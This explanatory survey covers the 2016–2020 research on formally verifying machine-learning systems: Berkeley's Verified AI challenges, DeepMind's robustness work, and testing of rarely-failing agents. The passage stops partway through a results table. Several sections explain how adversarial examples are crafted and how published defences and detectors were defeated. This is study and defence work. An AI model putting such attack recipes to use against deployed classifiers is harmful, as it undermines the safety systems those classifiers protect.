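# Verified artificial intelligence: the formal methods and industry research agendas of 2016–2020

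## What is formal verification, and why apply it to learning systems?

Formal verification is the practice of showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive algorithmic search, that a model of a system satisfies a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. It is part of a wider field, formal methods, which also covers the mathematical specification and design of systems and testing guided by a formal specification. Engineers apply formal verification mostly to computer chips, communication protocols and small pieces of critical software. Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups proposed extending it to systems that learn from data, such as the neural networks that detect pedestrians for driverless cars. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) called the goal "Verified AI", meaning AI-based systems proven to satisfy mathematically specified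 properties.

### Three inputs and an answer

A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ, which is the property to prove. It returns YES if S satisfies Φ in E, and some tools also provide a proof. Otherwise it returns NO, usually with a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation of Φ. Seshia (2021) writes the question as "Does S || E satisfy ϕ?", where || means that the system and environment run side by side.

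*Example - traffic light controller* (McMillan, 1998) works through a small example for SMV, a program that verifies hardware designs. A two-way north-south street crosses a one-way eastbound street. Sensors report waiting cars, and the controller switches three green lights. One lock keeps the eastbound light red while northbound or southbound traffic has green, and a second keeps the northbound and southbound lights red while eastbound traffic has green. All of this makes up S. The main specification is that the eastbound light is never green at the same time as either of the others. McMillan also requires that any waiting car eventually get a green light. Without this requirement, a controller that kept every light red forever would pass.

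The environment E is the traffic. Cars may arrive in any order and at any time. The only restriction is that no driver sits at a green light forever.

McMillan's first version looks sensible, but SMV finds a counterexample in which the northbound light goes off at the same instant the southbound light goes on. One piece of code sets the shared lock just as the other clears it. The result is undefined, so SMV checks both outcomes. If the lock ends up clear, the eastbound light can turn green while southbound traffic is moving. McMillan's repair makes each of the two lights wait if the other is about to go off. SMV then confirms that cross traffic never has green lights at the same time, but it also finds that a waiting northbound car may never get a green light. If the two lights go off at the same instant, each piece of code registers the other light as still on, so neither releases the lock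 and the controller gets stuck. After a second repair, all the properties hold.

They depend on the assumption about drivers, which McMillan does not prove. He warns that if any such assumption is false, everything "proved" from it is invalid. The same applies to S. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, defines verification as a proof that the *model* satisfies the specification, so the proof does not cover faults the model leaves out, such as a loose wire in a sensor.

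### How proof differs from testing

A tester could watch McMillan's first controller for a long time without seeing anything wrong, because the fault occurs only when two events happen in the same instant. SMV finds it by covering every sequence of events that the model allows. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." If testing finds n inputs on which a system fails, the engineer knows that at least n inputs cause failure. A guarantee requires some confidence that *at most* n inputs do.

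Some verifiers do not always give a firm answer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a verifier *sound* if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A verifier is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and reports only real violations. Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they use approximation to save computing time.

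For example, suppose a program takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs x − x, and the specification requires an output below 0.5. The true output is always 0. A quick method that tracks only ranges loses the fact that both terms are the same x, so it computes that the output lies between −1 and 1. That range includes forbidden values, so the method cannot confirm the property even though it is true. If the specification had only required an output below 2, the same range would have been enough for a valid proof. Loose bounds can prevent the verifier from proving a true property, but they never lead it to accept a false one.

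Seshia and colleagues use "formal verification" more loosely, for any technique that draws on formal methods, including simulations that use best-effort search to look for violations of a formal specification. This kind of search is more specifically called falsification. It is often the only method that works on an industrial system, and the counterexamples it finds are real violations, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets its specification.

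### Where it had already worked

Chip design is the standard success story for formal verification. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to get certain divisions wrong. The processor divides using a lookup table, and according to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a mathematical mistake in the table's definition had left out 16 entries, five of which could trigger the bug. Intel considered the bug extremely minor but ended up replacing the chips at a cost of $475 million. Ordinary testing is poor at catching such a fault, because a designer who believes a table entry can never be used has no reason to test it.

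Formal checks of arithmetic circuits later became routine at Intel. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel® Core™ i7 Processor Execution Engine* describes how the company went further with the Core i7, making formal verification the main check on the part of the chip that executes instructions and dropping conventional coverage-driven testing of that part altogether. The engineers used symbolic simulation, which runs a design on symbols that stand for all possible values rather than on particular numbers.

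Software has fewer such cases. The most famous is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that all other programs rely on. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) gave a machine-checked proof that its C code always follows an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof rules out several common kinds of error, including buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences, but it assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer have to trust the compiler, though there could still be faults in the cache handling, the assembly code and the boot code. The seL4 project also acknowledges that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

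### What changes when the system learns

For a chip or a kernel, the design of the system S is already written down as a circuit description or a C program. Seshia and colleagues observe that modelling it mainly means reducing it to a manageable size. A learned system has no such written design. Its developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the system learns its behaviour from data.

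When S is a neural network, it is a fully explicit mathematical object once training stops. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result, and applies a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Liu and colleagues stress how simple this computation is. The difficulty is that there are so many steps, and none of them corresponds to "this is a pedestrian".

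The specification, Φ, is a worse problem. *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) describes an image classifier as using a finite set of examples to approximate a function that models human perception. Nobody has a formula for human perception, so a verifier cannot compare the network with one. Seshia and colleagues sorted the difficulties into five challenges, including specification.

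By 2016, Nvidia had trained a network called PilotNet on data from human drivers to keep a car in its lane, and carmakers were planning to use neural networks to read traffic signs. The usual evidence for such a network was its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. This accuracy is an average over inputs much like the training data, and it doesn't show which inputs fail or how badly. Kwiatkowska's lecture describes a network that had won a competition on dashboard-camera images and got 95 per cent of unseen images right. Changing a single pixel in images from the competition's benchmark was enough for a red light to be classified as green, in one case with 95 per cent confidence.

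Developers also cannot rely on driving until rare failures appear. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, made the weakness of test accuracy impossible to overlook. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Exact search is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. It succeeded for every network and every sample they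 tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

A comparison with random noise shows why ordinary testing had missed this. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51 per cent right. On adversarial digits, with a distortion roughly a sixteenth as large, accuracy was zero. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling hardly ever hits. Examples made for one network could also fool others. Across six small digit classifiers, between 2 and 87 per cent of the examples made for one also fooled another, depending on the pair.

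Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much cheaper recipe. Consider a model that just multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shift every input by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum moves by ε·m·n. No single input has changed by more than ε, but a small digit image has 784 pixels, and 784 small pushes in the same direction make a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their recipe computes the change as

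η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J measures how wrong the network with weights θ is on input x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which each pixel must move to make the error grow, and the recipe moves each pixel by ε in that direction. One pass through the network is enough to compute it.

They tried this on a type of network that misread about 1 per cent of ordinary test digits. With ε at a quarter of the full range from black to white, it misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in these answers. A change of that size is visible, unlike the changes to the ostrich images, but people can still read the digits easily. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9 per cent, while training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86 and 90 per cent.

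The improved figure of 17.9 per cent counts failures under one method of attack, and a better attack can only raise it. Three years later, Goodfellow and Papernot described this limit of testing in a post. They pointed out that a model that withstands a quick gradient-based attack may still fail against a slower search by optimisation, and that a real attacker can choose inputs the tester never tried. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees on error rates, but these are often too conservative for engineers to use and typically cover only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged that "so far we only know how to test" and concluded that security guarantees require verification on unusual inputs.

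They acknowledged that verification had limits too. The verifiers of 2017 could show at best that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of one given input, a property now usually called local robustness. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which it ought to hold, and the size and shape of the neighbourhood are somewhat arbitrary. They even raised the possibility that no model will ever be both fully robust and accurate, in which case there would be nothing to verify. Their argument shows that testing cannot supply a guarantee, but not that any other method can. Adversarial examples, the problem that prompted the argument, are still being studied. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses the theory of why they exist.

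### Who took part

The researchers who took up the challenge came from different fields. The Berkeley group of Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry worked on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical things, and thought mainly about whole vehicles. The robust and verified AI team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, came from machine learning and wanted to train networks whose properties would be easier to prove.

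Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford had a background in verifying probabilistic systems. She and Xiaowei Huang, later at Liverpool, developed DLV, a tool that searches the neighbourhood of an image layer by layer for misclassifications. Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer at Stanford were among the developers of Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which adapt the logical solvers used in conventional verification to neural networks. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich built AI2 and ERAN, which pass whole sets of inputs through a network at once.

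Much of the American money came from DARPA. In August 2017 DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to guarantee the safety of vehicles and drones with learned components. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that existing safety practice assumed a system stops learning once it is in use. The programme therefore sought "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional safety case at design time, then monitor and update it in operation. The research institute SRI received $2.02 million of the funding, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. The people involved formed a small circle. The *2018 Program Agenda* (2018) of a conference that May lists Sandeep Neema of DARPA, followed the same morning by speakers from SRI, the software company Galois and Stanford.

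Alignment researchers mostly did not take part in this work. They study how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and they formed a largely separate community, with its own forums and its own worries about systems far more capable than a lane-keeping network. A widely read paper on research priorities for beneficial AI had included verification, and Seshia and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an alignment agenda from June 2016, as a source of ideas that theirs would complement. But formal methods researchers expect someone to supply a specification Φ, even if it only requires keeping a minimum distance from other objects, whereas many alignment researchers doubted that anyone could write down what people want from a highly capable system.

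## What did Berkeley's verified AI programme propose?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* began as a white paper for a workshop. Over two days in June 2016, Carnegie Mellon University held a technical workshop on safety and control for AI, then a public event on the same subject with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Scherlis (2016), in *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, invited researchers to give short talks based on white papers at the technical workshop. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) illustrated the problem with a driverless car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), the speakers included Jeannette Wing, a formal methods researcher then at Microsoft, and Dario Amodei of Google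 Brain, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Seshia and colleagues published their paper that July, revised it in October 2017 and rewrote it for *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. They asked what engineers would need to run a verifier on an AI system. Their main example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving through rush-hour city traffic. The 2017 version lists five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, finding powerful enough computational engines, and designing systems that are correct by construction. It pairs each challenge with a principle for meeting it.

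### Introspective environment modelling

Engineers usually deal with an uncertain environment by giving the model E more freedom than the real environment has, as McMillan did with the traffic at his lights. This doesn't work for a car in a city, because if the surrounding vehicles may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and the verifier reports a collision that no design could have avoided. Seshia and colleagues expected so many of these spurious reports that verification would be useless in practice. They also doubted that anyone could list all the features of a city street that matter.

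Their alternative, introspective environment modelling, starts from the car. Engineers analyse the system to find assumptions about its surroundings that are sufficient to guarantee Φ, and the system monitors whether those assumptions hold while it runs. The assumptions should be as weak as possible, because a guarantee that holds only on an empty road has little practical use. Ideally, people should also be able to understand them, so that the car can explain to its driver why it may be unable to keep its distance.

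Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, works through a small case. A driverless car travels at 20 metres per second in the left lane, with nothing ahead of it. The right lane holds a slow queue of five cars, A to E, and any of them might pull out. A laser sensor covers the whole scene, and Seshia assumes that its measurements are perfect. The driverless car needs 40 metres to stop. C, D and E are farther away than that, so the car can stop in time whatever they do. Using typical widths for lanes and vehicles, Seshia concludes that there will be no collision if A moves sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5. B's limit is lower because B is farther ahead and has more time to drift across. As a formula, the assumption is

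G[0,Δ] (v_A < 1) ∧ (v_B < 0.5),

where G[0,Δ] means "at every moment from now until Δ". Here Δ is the few milliseconds before the next sensor reading, when the car has to work out new limits. If A or B exceeds its limit, the car must do something about it, such as switching to a mode of operation with a weaker guarantee.

Seshia mistakenly allows the car two seconds to stop, which is how long it takes to cover 40 metres without slowing down. A car that brakes evenly from that speed over that distance needs four seconds, so the safe limit for B may well be lower. The idea doesn't depend on the exact figures, but the mistake supports Seshia's view that people should not have to derive such assumptions by hand.

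The specification also has to change. The car should never hit anything, but it can check only the objects its sensors detect, and only for a short time ahead. Seshia therefore replaces "never hit any object" with "do not hit any detected object within the next τ seconds". This is legitimate only if the second statement implies the first over those τ seconds, which it does here because the sensor covers the entire scene. The general problem is to find, given S, Φ and a model of the sensors, an assumption Ψ such that S satisfies "if Ψ, then Φ" in every environment consistent with the sensor model. Ψ must require little computation to monitor, and it should fail well before Φ does, so that there is time to react.

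Seshia describes an algorithm he had developed with Wenchao Li, Sadigh and Sastry for a simplified version of this problem. The road is a grid of ten squares. Car A must keep car B in sight, and car C can get in the way. At each step, A and C can move up to two squares forward and B only one. The algorithm treats this as a game between A and its environment. If A has a strategy that always works, no assumptions about the other cars are needed. Otherwise, the algorithm builds a graph of every way the other cars can force a failure. Each edge is weighted according to the penalty for handing control to the driver. The algorithm then looks for the set of edges with the lowest total weight that it can cut to remove every path from the start to a failure. Each cut edge becomes an assumption that the other cars will not make a certain move in a certain position.

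All the cuts must lie at least T steps before any failure. With T = 1, the algorithm returned three forbidden moves. In one, B advances one square while C advances two, which leaves C in a position to block A's view. If the other cars make this move, A alerts its driver at least one step before any failure.

Seshia acknowledges that the graph becomes unmanageable for large problems, that the method needs a world that engineers can sensibly divide into squares, and that his sensor model is highly simplified. He expects sensors to be easier to model than environments, because there are far fewer kinds of sensor than kinds of street. The monitor is still limited by the car's perception. The car must detect B before it can check how fast B is drifting, and if a neural network does the detecting and misses B, the monitor will miss any violation too.

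Later work applied the idea of monitoring assumptions to the network itself. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to derive the conditions that a perception network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. Proving that the network always meets them was infeasible, partly because the network is complex and partly because the sensor and the surroundings are so hard to model. The paper therefore proposes monitoring the outputs at run time and using the conditions to train and test the network.

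Human drivers need a different treatment because their behaviour varies so much. Seshia and colleagues recommended actively gathering data about them, both before the system is used and while it is in use. They had already built models of drivers from experiments with people in driving simulators. Such models are uncertain, and the researchers wanted the verifier to account for this.

### Specifying and modelling the learned component

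Nobody can define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian, so Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a safe distance from other objects.

The pedestrian detector is still part of S, so the verifier needs a model of it. Its network has too many parameters to analyse directly as part of a whole car, and it may keep learning after verification. Seshia and colleagues proposed replacing it with an abstraction, a simpler model that verification tools can handle. Because the guarantees of machine learning are usually probabilistic, the abstraction would have to express probabilities, including uncertain ones.

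They pointed to convex Markov decision processes as one way to do this. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states of a system, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The convex version allows a range of probabilities where the data do not determine a single value. If recorded traffic shows only that a following driver brakes in time in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, a verifier would have to show that the car meets its specification for every value in that range.

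Seshia and colleagues also hoped that learning systems would come to explain their predictions in a logical form that verification tools could use. When the whole car violates its specification, existing methods for explaining counterexamples might help show whether the learned component was responsible. For example, an engineer could check whether the car would still have crashed if the detector had given the right answer.

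This part of the agenda points to earlier work in both fields that might help, but gives no procedure for turning an object detector into something a verifier can handle. The 2022 version shows how far detectors were from that point. The group's networks by then had up to 60 million parameters, and one of their colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels could take 256^1,800,000 different values. The paper recommends searching descriptions of the scene instead of pixel values, with variables such as the colour of a car or the time of day, and using a renderer to turn each description into an image.

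### Control improvisation

Fast general-purpose programs, which Seshia and colleagues call computational engines, made advances in the formal verification of chips and software possible. One example is the SAT solver, which determines whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most existing engines give yes-or-no answers, but a car's designers also want to know how robustly it meets a requirement. Seshia and colleagues therefore called for engines for quantitative verification. They also wanted engines that could generate data for training and testing. A useful set of street scenes, for example, should contain only possible scenes, mostly resemble real traffic, and be varied.

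Control improvisation is a mathematical version of this task. It comes from music: the original aim was a program that could improvise on a jazz melody, following the harmonic rules of the style and staying recognisably close to the tune without playing the same thing every time. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, define an improviser as an algorithm that generates random strings w under the following conditions:

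- **Hard constraint:** every string belongs to a set I of legal strings.
- **Soft constraint:** with probability at least 1 − ε, the string also belongs to a smaller set A, for example the strings that resemble a reference.
- **Randomness:** the probability of each legal string lies between λ and ρ.

The settings of λ and ρ depend on the purpose. For a musician, it is enough that no melody comes up too often, so ρ is below 1 and λ can be zero. A tester may want every possible test to have some chance of appearing, so λ must be above zero.

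Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with strings of three binary digits. The hard constraint forbids two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint asks for strings that differ from 001 in at most one digit, and the legal ones are 000, 001 and 101. If every output must be one of these three (ε = 0), and no string may have a probability above 1/4 (ρ = 1/4), the problem has no solution, because the three probabilities add up to at most 3/4. Raising ρ to 1/3 solves the problem. So does raising ε to 1/4, which allows the improviser to choose evenly among the three strings and one other legal string, such as 100.

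In general, Fremont and colleagues prove that an improviser exists exactly when the two sets have suitable sizes:

1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ,  (1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|,  and  |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ.

The first two conditions on ρ ensure there are enough strings to share the probability, and the conditions on λ ensure there are not too many strings that each need a minimum share.

Whether an improviser can be found quickly therefore depends largely on how hard it is to count the strings. Fremont and colleagues give efficient algorithms for constraints written as deterministic finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and always have exactly one next step. If the automata may have several next steps, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Fremont and colleagues use SAT solvers to solve the problem approximately in such cases.

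For the car, the hard constraint could rule out scenes in which two vehicles occupy the same space, and the soft constraint could keep most scenes close to recorded traffic. The theory guarantees that the generated scenes meet these constraints, but not that the constraints capture what makes traffic realistic, which is much harder to define than a difference of one binary digit. In 2022 the Berkeley authors still described the theory as in its infancy.

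### Learning from counterexamples

The remaining challenge was to make verification part of the design process, so that a system satisfies its specification by construction. Seshia and colleagues based their answer on formal inductive synthesis, which generates a program from examples so that it satisfies a formal specification. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) describe a general scheme for this called oracle-guided inductive synthesis. A *learner*, which is an algorithm, proposes candidate programs, and an *oracle*, which is another algorithm or sometimes a person, answers the learner's queries. The learner may request an example of correct behaviour, a judgement on whether a given example is correct, or a counterexample to the current candidate.

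The best-known variant uses counterexamples. Suppose the task is to choose how far from a stationary obstacle a car travelling at 20 metres per second should start braking. The learner proposes 30 metres. The oracle finds a road surface on which the car needs 40 metres to stop, and returns this case as a counterexample. The learner raises its proposal to 40, and the oracle returns a more slippery surface on which the car needs 48. The learner proposes 48, and the oracle finds no further counterexamples.

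If the oracle can prove a candidate correct, the result is a verified program. However, Jha and Seshia also allow oracles that can only falsify candidates, which leaves the final program unproven. The loop must eventually stop if there are finitely many candidate programs, but it may never finish if there are infinitely many. Jha and Seshia also prove that an oracle that always returns the smallest counterexample does not enable a learner to find any programs that it could not find with arbitrary counterexamples.

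In formal synthesis, the learner looks for a program that satisfies a specification and agrees with all the examples, whereas training a neural network reduces an overall measure of error and allows some mistakes. Adding a counterexample to the training data therefore makes the network more likely to handle that case correctly, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The Berkeley group tried the approach on networks for driving. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, generated images that an object detector misclassified and added them to its training data. They recorded what the misclassified images had in common in "error tables", which they used to explain the detector's weaknesses and to guide how they generated more images. They compared this with standard data augmentation methods and judged it effective.

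*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) reports a more demanding test, in which the retrained network had to work inside an automatic emergency braking system. The experimenters retrained the network in two versions, each with a different measure of error, using counterexamples from an analysis of the whole braking system. Both versions reached about 92 per cent accuracy on validation images, but neither prevented the car from hitting an obstacle in an adversarial position. The collisions happened at lower speeds because the system recognised the obstacle earlier and braked sooner. This was an improvement, but the system still failed its specification, which required the car not to crash, because retraining on some counterexamples had not removed the others.

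A different approach, safe learning, limits the learned component. Engineers compute a safety envelope in advance, roughly the set of conditions within which the car can still avoid a collision, and the learning algorithm may adjust the controller only within that envelope. By 2022 the Berkeley researchers considered this a prominent example of progress, but they acknowledged that it did not fully deal with learned perception. For example, a car that fails to detect an obstacle can leave its envelope without registering the departure.

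### How the programme changed between versions

In July 2016, Seshia and colleagues defined verified AI as systems "proven to satisfy" their properties. By October 2017, they had adopted a much weaker definition: systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness". A car whose makers had searched hard for violations and found none would not qualify under the earlier definition, but might under the later one. The new wording matches their already loose use of "formal verification", which included simulation. However, the abstract of the 2017 version still describes the goal as systems that are "provably correct".

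The list of challenges also changed. In 2016, generating training data and scaling verification were separate challenges. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues merged them under computational engines, although their conclusion still gave the old list. The merger makes sense because a tool that searches for failures also produces examples for retraining. They also added correct-by-construction design, which kept the number of challenges the same. This addition suggests that checking a finished network is not enough, since a counterexample shows that the network fails but not which of its many parameters to change.

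Seshia and colleagues acknowledged early on that full correctness by construction is probably out of reach for autonomous driving, and recommended combining design-time and run-time verification.

The 2022 version kept the looser definition and the five challenges but offered three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all. Many of the additions deal with cases where a complete proof is unavailable. For the environment, the paper recommended using probabilities where the data are good enough and allowing any behaviour elsewhere. For large systems, it recommended verifying components separately and combining the results. This normally requires a specification for every component, and a pedestrian detector does not have one, so the paper proposed working backwards from the behaviour of the whole car to find constraints on the detector.

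They also stated that verifying AI systems is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give a correct answer in every case. Many AI systems also operate in environments that nobody can specify in advance. They concluded that there will always be environments in which a system has no provable guarantee, so they wanted it to monitor its own operation and have a safe fallback.

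## What did DeepMind's robust and verified AI team set out to do?

The Berkeley group started from a whole car and worked inwards to its neural network, whereas DeepMind's team started from the network. Its leader, Pushmeet Kohli, had joined from Microsoft Research around 2017. In the podcast interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he described the team's purpose as stress-testing machine learning systems, getting them to conform to the properties people expect, and finally proving mathematically that they do. The other members were Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang.

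In March 2019, four of them published a short statement of the programme, first titled "Towards Robust and Verified AI". The version on DeepMind's website, by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), is titled *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*.

### Bugs and specifications

The newer title takes the word "bug" from programming. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, meaning the system's intended functionality. Their example is an adversarial image, in which a tiny change makes a classifier label a sloth a race car. The original photograph would count as a success in a test set. The bug shows up only when someone adds the requirement that small changes to an image must not change its label.

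The DeepMind team treats a specification for a neural network as a relationship that must hold between its inputs and outputs. Examples include robustness to small input changes, safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, and predictions that obey the laws of physics. An engineer can check many such properties on the network alone, without modelling its environment, such as a city street. However, this definition blurs the difference between a written specification and what the designers intended. A network could satisfy every property on a list and still do something nobody wanted.

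The team worked on bugs in three ways. It searched for inputs that violate a specification. It trained networks to satisfy a specification as well as fit their data, mainly with interval bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's outputs for a range of inputs. It also developed a sound but incomplete proof method based on duality in optimisation. The search came first, and its results explain why the team wanted the other two approaches.

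### Why a weak attack gives false confidence

Goodfellow and Papernot had warned that a model might withstand a quick attack but fail against a slower one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) checked whether this was true of defences that other researchers had recently published.

They first defined what a defence ought to reduce. For each test image x with correct label y, take the worst error the network makes on any image within distance ε of x, then average over the test images:

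L(θ) = E[ max ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

Here m_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ measures how wrong its answer is. This average is called the adversarial risk. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack instead. The attack returns one altered image for each test image, and they report the average error on those images, L̂.

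An attack cannot find anything worse than the worst case, so L̂ can underestimate L but never overestimate it. Ordinary test error doesn't have this bias. Uesato and colleagues call the gap L − L̂ the model's *obscurity* to the attack. If L̂ is low, either the model has few adversarial examples or it has many that this attack cannot find, and L̂ alone isn't enough to tell which.

A defence can easily hide adversarial examples by accident. Most attacks follow the gradient. If a defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, there is no usable gradient, and the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers often got around this by making adversarial images for the undefended network and testing the defended one on them. But those images may fail simply because the two systems are different.

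For defences of this kind, Uesato and colleagues used an older optimisation method called SPSA, which needs no gradient. It nudges every pixel in one copy of the image up or down at random, makes the opposite nudges to a second copy, and compares the model's outputs on the two. Averaging over many pairs gives a rough direction in which to change the image. Where a defence had a usable gradient, they attacked the defence and the classifier together as a single network.

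They tested the defences on the standard collections ImageNet (photographs in many categories) and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten). Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under an attack of the original kind | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 15% | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 36% | about 1% |
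| A network that removes adversarial noise | ImageNet, ε = 2 | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which makes images more typical of the training data | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 75% | 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 47% | 51% |

The noise-removing network had won a competition for adversarial defences at the machine learning conference NIPS, and random padding and resizing had come second. The attackers in that competition had no access to the models, so the results were valid only for attackers who knew very little about them.

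Detecting adversarial examples worked no better. A detector that flagged unlikely-looking images caught 99.7 per cent of adversarial examples while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary images. Uesato and colleagues then searched for images that would fool the classifier and that the detector would also score as likely, and the detector caught none of them.

The exception was adversarial training, which makes new adversarial images at each step and trains the network on them. SPSA did slightly worse against it than the gradient attack did, and there were only 0.2 per cent of images on which SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed. Uesato and colleagues considered this "far from conclusive" evidence that the gradient attack was close to the best possible. Even if it was, the adversarially trained network was hardly safe, since it classified fewer than half the images correctly under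 attack.

A group led by Anish Athalye published similar conclusions while the DeepMind researchers were finishing their paper. The problem persisted. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

Uesato and colleagues concluded that designers should prefer models that are easy to attack, meaning that a fast search will find a failure if there is one. They call such models transparent. A developer who cannot find a model's failures cannot count them or train the model to avoid them.

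### Testing agents that rarely fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They looked for failures that would happen without an attacker, whereas adversarial images usually require one.

Suppose a carmaker decides that one crash caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth releasing only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, and random testing would take at least that many miles to give reasonable confidence that it does. More generally, an agent that fails with a small probability p has about a 37 per cent chance of passing 1/p random tests without failing. The paper's appendix overstates the difficulty by claiming that 2/p tests would find no failure more than half the time,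 when its own formula gives a chance of about 14 per cent.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Driving, an agent steers a car around a racetrack whose shape is set by 12 numbers, and it fails if the car hits a wall. In Humanoid, an agent has to keep a jointed body standing from a random starting pose, and it fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The agents were fairly reliable. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, a typical Humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes.

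Uesato and colleagues wanted a program that could predict the probability of failure from a track or a pose. Training one on the finished agent would require many examples of failure, and collecting them would take longer than training the agent had. They instead used records of the agent's training, because earlier versions of an agent fail far more frequently, often in situations similar to those in which the finished agent fails. They trained a neural network on these records to predict failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

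To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, picks the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent on it. If the agent succeeds, the tester draws a new batch. Running the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running the simulator.

Finding one failure doesn't tell a carmaker how often the car will fail. For this, the tester samples risky starting conditions more often than they would normally come up, then corrects for having done so:

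p̂ = (1/n) Σ wₜCₜ.

Cₜ is 1 if test t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight wₜ is the probability of the starting condition in normal use divided by the probability that the tester picks it. If a hairpin bend is four times as common in the tests as in normal use, each crash there counts as a quarter of a crash. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

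The table gives typical results. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
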